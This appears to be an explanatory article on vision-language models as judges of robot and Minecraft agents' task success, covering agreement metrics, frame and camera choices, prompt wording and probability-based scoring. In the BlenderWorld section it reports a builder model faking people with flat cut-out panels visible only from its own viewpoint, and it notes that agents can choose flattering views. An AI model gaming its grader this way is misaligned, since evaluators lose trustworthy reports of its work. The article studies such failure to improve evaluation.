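# Vision-language models as judges of embodied agents' task success, and how their scores compare with human ratings

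## What a vision-language judge replaces, and how agreement with people is measured

An embodied agent is a system that acts through a body in a physical or simulated world, such as a robot arm in a kitchen or a player character in the game Minecraft. A rollout is one recorded attempt by the agent to follow an instruction, from start to end, and the program that picks the agent's movements is its policy. To evaluate a policy, researchers run many rollouts and score each one. Increasingly, they leave the scoring to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. A VLM used this way is called a judge, and it receives the instruction and pictures of the rollout and returns a verdict.

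The judge stands in for one of two older scorers: a program that reads the simulator's state, or a person who watches.

### Programs, people and models as scorers

A simulator keeps an exact record of where everything is, so a few lines of code can often check whether a task succeeded. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a large suite of Minecraft tasks, including 1,581 "programmatic" tasks that are checked this way. Success in these tasks is a function $f_S: s_t \to \{0,1\}$, which takes the state of the game world at time $t$ and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Such a function can instantly and consistently determine, for example, whether the player has crafted a gold pickaxe.

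A physical robot provides no such record. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) defines the task in the same form, as a function $T: S \to \{0,1\}$ from states to success, but its automatic scorer must approximate $T$ from a camera image alone. Moving the experiment into a simulator does not really solve the problem, because simulators reproduce contact and friction imperfectly, and cloth and liquids are hard to simulate well enough for the results to carry over to a real robot.

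A program can't check some goals even when the whole state is available. Fan and colleagues list another 1,560 tasks that they call creative, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside. These tasks have no success function because nobody has a workable definition of success for them. Code could check parts of "build an epic modern house with two floors and a swimming pool" by counting floors and looking for water, but it can't check whether the house is "epic", or whether the result of "build a nice house" is "nice".

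Programmed success checks can be unreliable even for simple household tasks in simulation. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the checks built into RoboCasa365, a simulated-kitchen benchmark with tasks such as closing a door or placing a mug. People labelled 6,500 rollouts, 3,762 as successes and 2,738 as failures. The checks matched those labels on only 69.09% of rollouts, passing 22.32% of the failures and rejecting 37.16% of the successes. In one rollout, the mug ended up near the coffee dispenser, as the check required, but lying on its side. In another, the robot had to lower the heat of a kettle but turned the knob up instead. The check still returned success because the knob ended within the range that counts as low. In both cases the simulator's record was exact, but the check's written condition covered only part of the task.

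Evaluating robot policies by hand is slow. According to Zhou and colleagues, the evaluation of OpenVLA, a general-purpose robot policy, took more than 2,500 rollouts at three institutions and over 100 hours of human labour. Someone normally stays with the robot throughout to supervise it, put the objects back and record the score, so testing a single version of a policy can take days. Even a perfect automated judge would replace only the scoring, and someone would still have to put the objects back, so Zhou and colleagues also trained a second policy to do that.

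A VLM judge could replace a human rater with little loss of flexibility. It can follow an instruction that nobody has translated into code, and it needs no access to the simulator's state. Whether its verdicts are as trustworthy as a person's has to be tested, usually by having people and the judge score the same rollouts and using the people's labels or scores as the reference.

### Success, progress and quality

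Comparing a model's scores with human ratings only makes sense if the model and the human raters are judging the same thing. "Success" can mean whether the agent reached the goal, how far it got, or how good its result or method was.

*ManiTaskGen* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the first two side by side. Its agents, VLMs that steer a simulated household robot, earn 25 points for each of four steps: going to the right starting place, grasping the right object, carrying it to the right destination and putting it down in the right spot. Success requires all four. On tasks that chain two such moves, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 45.3 points out of 100 and succeeded in 0.0% of attempts, while GPT-5.2 averaged 72.8 points and succeeded in 20.0%. On their own, the points make both agents look far more useful than they are, but without them the weaker agent would seem unable to do anything.

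Successful runs can differ in quality, which a success label doesn't show. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers sorted 908 successful robot runs into high, medium and low quality. A run counted as high quality if the robot went straight to the object and picked it up without hesitation, while a run with several drops and failed grasps could count as low.

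Two policies can also make equal progress on a task but differ in quality. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities ran two policies back to back on the same task. They gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, said which they preferred, and wrote down why. They regularly gave both policies the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for instance because one robot moved more swiftly or confidently.

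When the judge is being evaluated, it matters whether the judge and the human rater are answering the same question. If a person gives an attempt credit for getting most of the way and the judge marks it as incomplete, both may be right about the question each was answering, but the comparison counts the difference as the judge's error.

### A worked example: 100 robot clips

Most checks of a judge begin with yes-or-no verdicts on rollouts that people have already labelled. *OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) introduces a video model that generates footage of what a robot would do. Wu and Gao wanted to use the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to judge whether the robot in that footage succeeded, so they first tested it on 100 clips of real robots from the evaluations of Atreya and colleagues. People had labelled 50 of the clips as successes and 50 as failures. The judge was given the task instruction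 and 32 frames from each clip.

The judge matched the human label on 78 clips, with a recall of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.90. Recall is the share of true successes that the judge calls successes, and specificity is the share of true failures that it calls failures. The four counts in the table are reconstructed from these reported rates and the totals of 50 true successes and 50 true failures.

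| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: success** | 33 hits | 17 misses | 50 |
| **Human: failure** | 5 false positives | 45 correct rejections | 50 |
| **Total** | 38 | 62 | 100 |

In the usual notation the hits are true positives ($TP$), the misses are false negatives ($FN$), and the correct rejections are true negatives ($TN$); false positives are $FP$. The simplest measures follow directly:

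$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{33}{50} = 0.66, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP} = \frac{45}{50} = 0.90$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{\text{all clips}} = \frac{78}{100} = 0.78$$

Recall alone is not enough to assess a judge, because one that calls everything a success has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0. A judge that calls everything a failure has the reverse. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, so guessing scores 0.50 whatever the mix of outcomes. Here it is $(0.66+0.90)/2 = 0.78$, the same as plain accuracy, because the set contains equal numbers of successes and failures. Balanced accuracy does not show the direction of the errors. People counted 50 successes and this judge reports 38, but a judge with the two rates swapped would report 62 and also score 0.78.

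F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the judge's "success" verdicts that are right. Precision here is $33/38 = 0.87$, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{66}{88} = 0.75$$

The F1 formula leaves out correct rejections, so it does not count the failures a judge correctly recognises. F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive, and the same 100 verdicts give an F1 of 0.80 when that class is failure. The robot-safety benchmark *SafeStage* (2026) reports an F1 of 97.26% for its automatic evaluators with safety violations as the positive class, so that figure is not comparable with an F1 for task success.

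Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.78, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge's and people's verdicts were independent. The judge labels 38% of clips as successes, and people label 50% as successes. Independent verdicts would therefore agree on success in $0.38 \times 0.50 = 0.19$ of cases and on failure in $0.62 \times 0.50 = 0.31$, so $p_e = 0.19 + 0.31 = 0.50$. This gives $\kappa = (0.78 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.56$, a little over half of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

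Finally, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0, the Pearson correlation between the two sets of verdicts reduces to

$$r = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(FN+TN)(TP+FN)(FP+TN)}} = \frac{1485 - 85}{\sqrt{38 \cdot 62 \cdot 50 \cdot 50}} = 0.58$$

Wu and Gao report 0.58 as well, which is some reassurance that the reconstructed table is right.

This judge rarely marks a failure as a success, but it misses about a third of the successes. With 50 successes, the standard error on the recall is about 0.07, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from the low 0.50s to the high 0.70s. The check also used real footage, while the judge was used to score generated footage, so these results may not carry over.

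### The same judge on a different mix of outcomes

Wu and Gao deliberately balanced their set, but ordinary evaluations are seldom balanced. If the same judge, with the same two error rates, scored a weak policy that succeeds in 100 of 1,000 rollouts, it would find 66 of the 100 successes and wrongly pass 90 of the 900 failures.

| Measure | Half the rollouts succeed | One in ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
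| Recall | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The judge's ability has not changed. Its accuracy rises because failures are common and it recognizes them well, but most of its "success" verdicts are now wrong. It would also report 156 successes instead of the actual 100, whereas it under-reported successes on the balanced set. A success rate from a judge therefore needs to be corrected for the judge's error rates.

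Accuracy and F1 can also overstate a judge's performance when successes are common. On a set where 90% of rollouts succeed, a judge that always answers "success" has an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.95, but a kappa of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

Kappa exposes that trick, but it can depend heavily on the mix of outcomes. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa is 0.18 if 52 of those agreements are "yes" and one is "no", but 0.77 if they split 27 to 26. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, which examines simple cases with two raters and two outcomes, this paradox of high agreement and low kappa tends to appear once one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases. Robot evaluations often pass that mark. Eleven of the twelve VLM agents that Dai and colleagues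 tested failed more than 60% of their tasks. A low kappa on a lopsided set may therefore reflect the set as much as the judge. The four counts are the most useful thing a paper can print, since a reader can compute every measure above from them.

### When the verdict is a score or a ranking

A judge that rates a Minecraft house out of ten produces no hits and misses, so papers turn to correlation. For $n$ rollouts with human scores $x_i$ and judge scores $y_i$, and averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, Pearson's correlation is

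$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, even if the judge and the human give different scores. Subtracting the averages removes a constant offset, and dividing by the spread removes a difference in scale. A judge can therefore have a perfect correlation with the human scores even if it rates every house two points higher, or squeezes the full range of human scores into the range from 6 to 8.

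Dai and colleagues compared a VLM judge with human raters on open-ended tasks, such as making a desk cleaner, for which they could not write an automatic check. The human raters put the success rates of three agents at 30%, 33% and 35%, and the judge put them at 34%, 38% and 40%. The correlation between the two sets of rates is above 0.99, but three pairs are far too few for a correlation to mean much, and the judge's rates were four or five points too high each time. The judge and the human raters disagreed on 22.7% of individual episodes, and most of those disagreements must have cancelled out for the overall rates to be so close.

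Kendall's tau drops the sizes of the scores and keeps only their order. Take every possible pair of items, count the pairs that both scorers put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders ($D$), and divide the difference by the number of pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tied scores require an adjusted version of tau. In the example above, the judge ranks the three agents exactly as people do, so $\tau = 1$. That may be enough for choosing between policies, but it is not enough for reporting a success rate. Tau also ignores distance, so swapping two policies half a point apart lowers it as much as swapping two thirty points apart. With few items, tau changes in coarse steps. Seven policies make 21 pairs, and a single swapped pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.90.

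Pearson correlation and Spearman correlation, which is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, can favour different systems. Wu and Gao compared three versions of their video model by how closely the judge's results for seven policies tracked the real-world results. The version with the highest Pearson correlation (0.867) had the lowest Spearman correlation (0.643). The version with the highest Spearman correlation (0.750) had a Pearson correlation of 0.852. Some of this mismatch may arise because they computed the Pearson correlation from success rates and the ranks from head-to-head comparisons.

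### How well people agree with one another

The natural standard for a judge is inter-rater agreement, which is how often two people agree about the same rollouts. A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time is about as good as another rater if two people also agree 80% of the time, but noticeably worse if they agree 95% of the time.

In three studies, every vision-language judge agreed with human labels less often than people agreed with each other, by at least nine percentage points. Lyu and colleagues had a second annotator relabel 1,000 of their kitchen rollouts, and the new labels matched the originals on 95.4%. GPT-6.1 Sol, judging directly from the instruction and the final frames, matched the human labels on 86.12% of the full set. On 100 of the open-ended household episodes, three raters working for Dai and colleagues agreed pairwise on 94.0% of labels, with a Fleiss' kappa (similar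 to Cohen's, but for more than two raters) of 0.851. Of the three judges they tried, GPT-5.6-Luna matched the human consensus on 79%, Claude-Haiku-4.5 on 75% and Gemini-3.5-Flash on 84%. In *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), where the task was to name the type and outcome of a robot's failure, human agreement was 92.5% and Gemini's agreement with the final human reference was 82.2%.

These comparisons are rough. The Gemini figure in *RoboFailAtlas* is an average Jaccard score, the number of labels two sets share divided by the number that appear in either, and it is comparable only with a human figure computed the same way. Dai and colleagues compare people with each other but compare judges with a consensus, which is easier to match because it reduces the effect of individual raters' mistakes. If that consensus is a majority vote, a pairwise agreement of 94.0% implies that the average rater matched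 it on 97 of the 100 episodes, which puts the best single judge 13 points behind people rather than ten.

Human agreement also varies with the material being rated. Annotators for *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark for robot video models, judged whether a clip contained a failure. Their kappa was 0.77 on clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 on clips longer than 80 seconds. Human agreement on short clips is therefore a poor baseline for a judge that grades long ones.

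One person's quality scores are less reliable than an average over several raters, so testing a judge against a single person makes it look worse than it is. In *BOT-Scale* (2026), eight people rated 800 robot videos from 1 to 5. Reliability was 0.82 for a single rater and about 0.95 for the eight-rater average. If raters' errors are independent, even a judge that reproduced their shared opinion exactly would correlate with any one of them at only about 0.91, the square root of 0.82. High agreement among raters can also overstate how much they agree about quality. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored robot runs from 1 to 10, and each expert's ranking correlated with the consensus of the others at 0.91 on average. But the experts also knew whether each attempt had succeeded, and in ambiguous cases they weighed completion first, so some of their agreement was probably about success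 rather than quality.

A model can also agree with human labels more often than a second person does. The multi-step evaluator that Lyu and colleagues propose matches the human labels on 96.83% of rollouts, slightly more than their second annotator did on the relabelled sample. This does not make it a better observer than a person, because its judgments could reflect more of the first annotators' habits than the second annotator's do.

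People can agree and still be wrong. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, a comparison of agreement measures, defines validity as agreement with a gold standard and reliability as agreement between raters who have no gold standard. Studies of VLM judges generally treat human labels as the gold standard, but the evidence they offer for those labels is reliability. Raters who watch the same video can all miss the same things. If the camera angle hides a two-millimetre gap under a lid, two careful people may both call the lid closed, and a judge that makes the same mistake from the same frames is scored as correct. *SafeStage* had human reviewers watch rendered videos, in which brief contacts and small clearance violations are hard to see, so it treats their labels as a check on visual consistency and not as an error-free physical reference. For such events the simulator's record is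 more accurate, but a physical robot has no such record.

Open-ended goals may have no single correct label. Dai and colleagues reviewed the episodes on which people and the judge had disagreed, and attributed 47.1% of the disagreements to errors by the judge. They classed the rest as ambiguous but acceptable.

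## What the judge is shown and how it returns a verdict

A person scoring a robot can lean over the table to check whether a lid is shut, but a model used as a judge receives only the images that researchers send it. Their prompt also limits the form of its answer. Changing the images or the answer format can change the verdict, even for the same model and the same attempt.

### One attempt, from recording to score

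*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) presents a Minecraft agent that writes code to build simple structures. Its judge is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One task is to build a wooden pole three blocks high. The agent runs its code and then moves to a spot with a view of the pole. The software places a virtual camera at the player's head, facing the way the player faces, and saves one screenshot.

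The prompt combines the screenshot with the task and a text summary of the game, including the nearby blocks and the player's inventory. The instructions for building tasks make the screenshot the main evidence. GPT-4o answers in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with fields for its reasoning, a true-or-false success flag and a critique. A program reads the flag. If it is true, the agent stores its code for reuse and gets a new task. If it is false, the critique goes into the prompt for the next try.

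GPT-4o sometimes returned its verdict as invalid JSON, so Smyth and Suglia added an instruction that the answer must begin with an opening curly brace.

Robot attempts go through the same steps, but the recording is usually a video, often from several cameras, so researchers have to choose which moments and views to send to the judge.

### A single screenshot

A single picture of a house shows the front and perhaps one side, so a judge given only that picture cannot detect whether the agent built the back wall.

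The hardest structure for Smyth and Suglia's judge to verify was a pyramid with square tiers six, four and two blocks wide. The judge passed four of ten attempts, but Smyth and Suglia found only two correct pyramids when they checked the game worlds themselves. A poor viewpoint is a plausible cause of the discrepancy. The agent under test picks the view from which the judge grades it, and Smyth and Suglia list its choice of viewpoint among its weaknesses. A Minecraft player's eyes are about 1.6 blocks above the ground, so a player standing at ground level can't see the tops of the upper two tiers or the far side of the pyramid.

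### Which frames of a video

A video can show how the robot reached the final state, but sending every frame is expensive, so researchers often send a sample. The smallest useful sample is one frame from the start and one from the end. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, two of which had released only start and end frames. Without the start frame, the judge can't tell whether the robot put a cup on the shelf or the cup was already there. But two frames leave out everything in between, and some tasks, such as pressing a button on a phone, may leave no trace in the last frame.

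*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presents a judge that anyone can download and run. It receives ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera. Wu and Gao sent 32 frames to GPT-5, and Navasardyan and colleagues sent the same number to models that don't accept video. When the number of frames is fixed, the gaps between them grow with the length of the recording. Sampling at a fixed interval, such as every 30th frame, keeps the gaps constant but sends more images for longer attempts.

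The table shows this for a 60-second video at 30 frames per second. The last column gives the chance that at least one frame shows a half-second event, such as a brief drop, if the event is equally likely at any moment.

| Frames sent | Images | Gap between frames | Chance of catching a half-second event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 2 | 60 s | about 0% |
| Four, evenly spaced | 4 | 20 s | 2.5% |
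| Ten, evenly spaced | 10 | 6.7 s | 7.5% |
| 32, evenly spaced | 32 | 1.9 s | 26% |
| Every 30th frame | 60 | 1 s | 50% |

Even 32 frames would miss the drop about three times in four. Sampling every 30th frame also leaves out the final state here, because the last sampled image comes from a second before the end, unless someone adds the last frame.

Whether a missed event matters depends on the task. If a robot drops a sponge, then picks it up and puts it in the sink, the judge can miss the drop and still correctly mark the task a success. But if the robot drops a full cup, the half-second the judge wasn't shown may contain the failure.

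Chen's tests give some idea of how much extra frames help. They measure AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. On 459 attempts from labs and robots outside its robot-specific training data, Chen's judge reached 0.890 with ten frames and 0.776 with just the final frame from each camera. Going from four frames to ten made less difference. The model Chen started from scored 0.880 with four and 0.900 with ten, and the prompt's wording also changed, so even that small gain may not come from the extra frames.

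More frames help only if the judge uses them. In one kitchen video that Navasardyan and colleagues examined, a robot drops an apple about 63 seconds in, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, still returned a verdict of "success" and described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl.

### Which cameras

Eight of the 14 sources in *FailBench* supply a single view, three supply two views, and three supply three. In a single view, the gripper can hide the grasp, or an object on the table can look as if the robot is holding it. An overhead camera shows where a peg is but not how deep it sits. A wrist camera shows the fingers up close but, as Chen notes, often leaves the object or the target out of frame.

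Adding cameras solves this only if the judge reconciles their views. In another attempt from *FailBench*, a robot had to put grapes in a box, but its gripper never closed. The grapes seem to be between the jaws in one camera view, but the other two show them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B-it received all three views, wrote that the grapes were inside the jaws and answered "success".

Chen's judge uses a mix of images that takes less compute: ten frames from the main camera and only the last frame from each of the others. This gives it several angles on the final state but only one on everything before. It can still miss a grasp that slips halfway through if the robot's arm blocks the main camera's view.

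Image size also limits what the judge can see. In a shot of a whole workspace, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is seated, according to Navasardyan and colleagues. Wu and Gao's frames were 512 by 288 pixels, and Chen aims for 288 pixels on the short side in preprocessing. At that size, a small gap can disappear from every frame, however many the judge receives. One remedy is to crop the image to the relevant area.

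Four of the sources in *FailBench* recorded force or sound, which might reveal whether a part clicked into place, but the judges received only images and the instruction.

### Views chosen by a second agent

A finished 3D object has no recording, so someone has to choose the viewpoints for judging it. In *BlenderWorld*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to build scenes in Blender, an open-source 3D program, and had a second agent choose the viewpoints. The builders are software agents without bodies, but grading their scenes raises the same viewpoint problem as grading a Minecraft house.

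The second agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, reads the task and grading criteria and opens the finished project. It picks eight camera positions that should reveal the relevant details and renders an image from each. It may move the camera or change the framing, but it must not alter the scene's shapes, materials or lighting.

The extra views can expose a trick that works from only one side. One task asked for two people inspecting a soybean field. GPT-6 Astra, which built the scene, cut the people out of a reference photograph and pasted them onto flat panels. Both are visible in the builder's own picture, but they vanish when the camera moves to the side.

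Even eight good views can't show everything. A sofa was supposed to have 150 mm wooden legs with casters underneath, but Claude Opus 5 built 102 mm legs on 48 mm casters, which made the overall height look right. Fang and colleagues caught the error because they send 58.2% of their criteria to another judge, which inspects the project file. The second agent knows the criteria when it chooses its views, so it may also miss a defect that no criterion anticipates. If the new views conflict with pictures or videos that the builder exported, the exported files take precedence. This ties the grading to what the builder delivered, but it could also let a flattering picture go uncorrected.

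### How the prompt defines success

The same images can lead to different verdicts if the prompts define success differently. Wu and Gao's prompt counts a task as successful "only if the task is fully completed as described". Smyth and Suglia's prompt in *VoyagerVision* includes the line "Exceeding the task requirements is also considered a success". If the task were to build a pole three blocks high, a five-block pole would pass under Smyth and Suglia's prompt but could reasonably fail under Wu and Gao's.

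Both judges are prompted to count partial completion as failure. In that case, Smyth and Suglia's judge returns "false" and a critique to help the agent on its next try, while Wu and Gao's returns a success score of 0 and a separate progress score from 0 to 100. *MCU* (2023), a Minecraft benchmark, includes partial credit in the verdict itself, giving 0.4 to 0.6 when behaviour partly fits a rule.

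Chen's definition requires the robot to have completed the instruction by the end of the attempt, so a robot that puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off has failed. Wu and Gao's wording doesn't settle that case.

A prompt may also need a rule for things the judge can't see. Smyth and Suglia's prompt includes an example in which no pole is visible, and the correct answer is "false", with advice to stand where the pole is in view. Fang and colleagues give zero to any criterion without supporting evidence. Such rules guard against unearned passes, but they also make the judge fail successful attempts when a bad camera angle hides the evidence.

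### Forms of verdict

A yes-or-no verdict is easy to turn into a success rate, but it omits how far the attempt got and how sure the judge was, and it usually leaves no room for "can't tell". In Chen's evaluation, one person labelled 200 robot videos from public datasets and found 65 too unclear to call a success or a failure. A judge that must answer yes or no will still give a verdict on those 65. Tests of binary judges often exclude borderline attempts too. Navasardyan and colleagues left out attempts that three of their sources had classed as suboptimal, partly complete or nearly complete, so their results provide little evidence of how judges handle such cases.

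A **progress score** from 0 to 100 distinguishes a near miss from an attempt that made no progress. But Wu and Gao's prompt defines only the ends of the scale and labels everything between them "partial progress". If a robot finishes the two easy steps of a four-step task but not the two hard ones, a judge could reasonably give it 50 or 20. The score also doesn't show which steps the robot completed.

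**Levels on several dimensions.** Fang and colleagues' judge rates each scene from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, including realism, layout and physical plausibility. The prompt describes the levels, so 5 or 6, for instance, means acceptable with clear defects. With ratings $d_1$ to $d_8$, the combined score is

$$S_{\text{dim}} = 100 \times \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_8}{80}$$

Averaging lets high ratings offset low ones. A scene with six ratings of 8 and two of 2 scores 65, the same as a scene with four 6s and four 7s, even though the first has two serious flaws. The lowest possible score is 10, because no rating can be below 1.

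Fang and colleagues also use a list of pass-or-fail criteria for each task, with more weight on the important ones. They compared both methods with the majority preference of three human reviewers on 147 pairs of scenes. With GPT-5.6-terra as the judge, the pass-or-fail scores matched the reviewers' preference on 73.47% of pairs, the ratings on 79.59% and the average of the two on 82.99%. The two methods therefore seem to measure somewhat different things. On the 70 pairs with the closest scores, the average matched the reviewers' preference only 68.57% of the time.

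**A choice between two attempts.** Instead of scoring each attempt, a judge can watch two and pick the better one. This avoids the question of what a 50 means. Wu and Gao had GPT-5 compare seven robot policies in 65 scenes, with every pair of policies in each scene, which gives $65 \times 21 = 1{,}365$ choices. They turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy $i$ a strength $s_i$ such that

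$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between two policies' strengths. Adding 5 to every strength would not change its output, so the result can't show whether the policies are any good. If all seven policies almost always failed, the judge could still rank them by how they failed.

For tasks with natural steps, *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal* (ElMallah, Chhajer and Lee, 2025) proposes StepEval, a framework in which the judge decides separately whether the robot completed each step, or subgoal. For a task with $n$ steps, the judge returns a list $(y_1, \dots, y_n)$, where $y_i$ is 1 if it decides the robot completed step $i$ and 0 otherwise. The whole task succeeds only if every entry is 1.

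Their example is a robot from earlier work that had to pick up its spatulas, flip a pancake and put it on a plate. One policy succeeded at the whole task only 17% of the time, but it completed the first two steps every time, so all its failures were at the last step.

StepEval is a design for others to build on, so its value depends on how well a judge can recognise the steps. The judge can answer for all the steps in one query or take them one at a time. ElMallah and colleagues put the cost of evaluating an attempt at

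$$C = \alpha \frac{T}{1000} + \beta M$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt, $M$ is the number of images, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the prices per thousand tokens and per image. With four steps and ten images, separate queries would pay for 40 images instead of ten, unless each query gets only the frames for its own step.

Errors also accumulate across steps. If a judge recognises each completed step 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass all four steps of a successful attempt only $0.95^4 \approx 81\%$ of the time. ElMallah and colleagues point out that errors may be correlated, since the steps build on each other, so the real loss could be smaller.

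Checking a list of steps can also miss damage that happens between or after them. A robot might pick up a cup, pour the water and put the cup down, passing every step, and then knock the cup over as its arm moves away. Someone also has to write the steps, and a robot that reaches the goal another way may fail some of them.

### Reading a probability from the model's scores

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes that token more likely. The difference between the logits for "true" and "false" shows how much more likely one answer was than the other, which the written answer alone does not show.

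Chen's judge skips the written answer. It takes the logit $z_1$ for "true" and the logit $z_0$ for "false" at the point where the answer would begin, and converts them into a probability of success:

$$p = \frac{e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}{e^{(z_0+b_0)/T} + e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(z_1 - z_0) + (b_1 - b_0)]/T}}$$

The biases $b_0$ and $b_1$ can correct for a model's tendency to favour one of the words regardless of the images. $T$ is the temperature (not the token count in the cost formula). A value above 1 moves the probability towards 0.5, and a value below 1 moves it towards 0 or 1. The released judge uses $T = 0.9$, $b_0 = 0.00012$ and $b_1 = -0.00012$.

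Suppose that $z_1 = 2.0$ and $z_0 = 0.5$. The difference is 1.5, and the biases are too small to matter, so

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.5/0.9}} = 0.84$$

With $T = 1$ the answer would be 0.82, and with $T = 2$ it would be 0.68. If the biases are equal, changing the temperature never moves a probability across 0.5, so it affects how confident the judge looks but not which attempts it passes. A bias can change the verdict. If $b_1$ were $-2$, the same logits would give 0.36, turning the success into a failure.

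These settings come from particular data and may not suit a new robot. The judge's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of 0.032 on a familiar type of robot, but by 0.148 on attempts from unfamiliar setups.

In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to track progress during an attempt. They tell the model that the video shows a robot completing the task and ask whether this is true. The score is the log probability of the token "True", normalized over the whole vocabulary rather than over just "True" and "False". Scoring longer and longer parts of the video gives a curve that should rise as the robot nears its goal.

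To plot the curve, they rescale each video so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is about 1. This makes the shape easier to read but removes the overall level, so a failed attempt also reaches about 1 at its best moment. To detect success, they use the unscaled probabilities, but these aren't literal chances of success either. On 150 successful attempts, the average score was $-1.68$ with the right instruction and $-5.04$ with an instruction from another task, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006. The gap is large and useful, but a cutoff of 0.5 would reject many of the successes.

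### Probabilities or written numbers

The simpler method is to ask the model to write a number. Chen and colleagues suspected that this hides what open models understand, because language models handle precise numbers poorly. They compared their method with GVL, an earlier method that shuffles the frames of a video and asks the model to write a progress score for each. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's scores and the true order of the frames in robot demonstrations.

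| Model | Written progress scores | Probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | -0.019 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.218 | 0.874 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.572 | 0.430 |

The two open models did far better with token probabilities, while Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with written numbers. Chen and colleagues think part of the reason is that Google's interface wraps every prompt in a chat format, which also hurt their method on open models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answer's form, because GVL shuffles the frames while the token method receives them in order, which makes the order easier to recover.

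Token probabilities have practical drawbacks too. They require access to the model's internal scores, which not every company provides, and they depend on which word the prompt asks for. They also don't explain the verdict, so an agent like Smyth and Suglia's would get no critique to act on.

Writing the probability as a number may reduce accuracy less for newer models. In Chen's October 2026 comparison, GPT-6 Astra received only four frames and wrote its probability of success as a number. It reached an AUROC of 0.987 on 268 attempts by one type of robot, compared with 0.993 for Chen's own judge, which used ten frames and the token formula.

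## Grading open-ended builds in Minecraft

No program can check whether a house looks good, so VLM judges of open-ended Minecraft builds are compared with human opinions. Published results range from agreement on 62.5% of pairs to a correlation of 0.988. Both results are for OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, and much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers chose to compare.

### How people grade builds

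In the Generative Design in Minecraft competition, entrants write programs that generate whole settlements. A human panel rates each settlement on how well it adapts to its surroundings, how well it functions, whether it evokes a story, and how it looks.

BEDD, a dataset from the MineRL BASALT competition for Minecraft agents, uses comparisons instead of numerical scores. People watch two attempts at the same task and decide which is better, both on parts of the task and on attributes such as how human the player seems. Comparing is easier than scoring, but someone still has to spend time judging each pair.

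The benchmark *MCU*, short for Minecraft Universe, had twenty experienced players spend an hour each grading recordings. They produced 236 usable comparisons and 227 ratings, or about 2.6 minutes per usable judgment. At that pace, people would need about 180 hours to grade the 4,200 recordings from the benchmark's main test, in which four agents attempt 35 tasks 30 times each. In a trial on 30 samples, the benchmark's automatic grader was 4.8 times as fast as people and cost about an eighth as much.

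### The first VLM graders

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Creative Agents*, gave the grading to GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model to accept images. Four agents each built from 20 instructions, such as "a huge Minecraft volcano built of ice", and the judge saw screenshots of the results. One prompt showed two builds side by side and asked which was better. The other showed a single build and asked for a score out of ten on each of four aspects, plus a total:

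- correctness, or whether the build matches the instruction
- complexity, or whether it is large and elaborate
- quality, or whether it looks good
- functionality, or whether it has the rooms and entrances a house needs

Zhang and colleagues then asked 49 people the same questions. They took the majority vote for each pair. They standardised each person's scores to correct for harsh and generous raters, then averaged the results.

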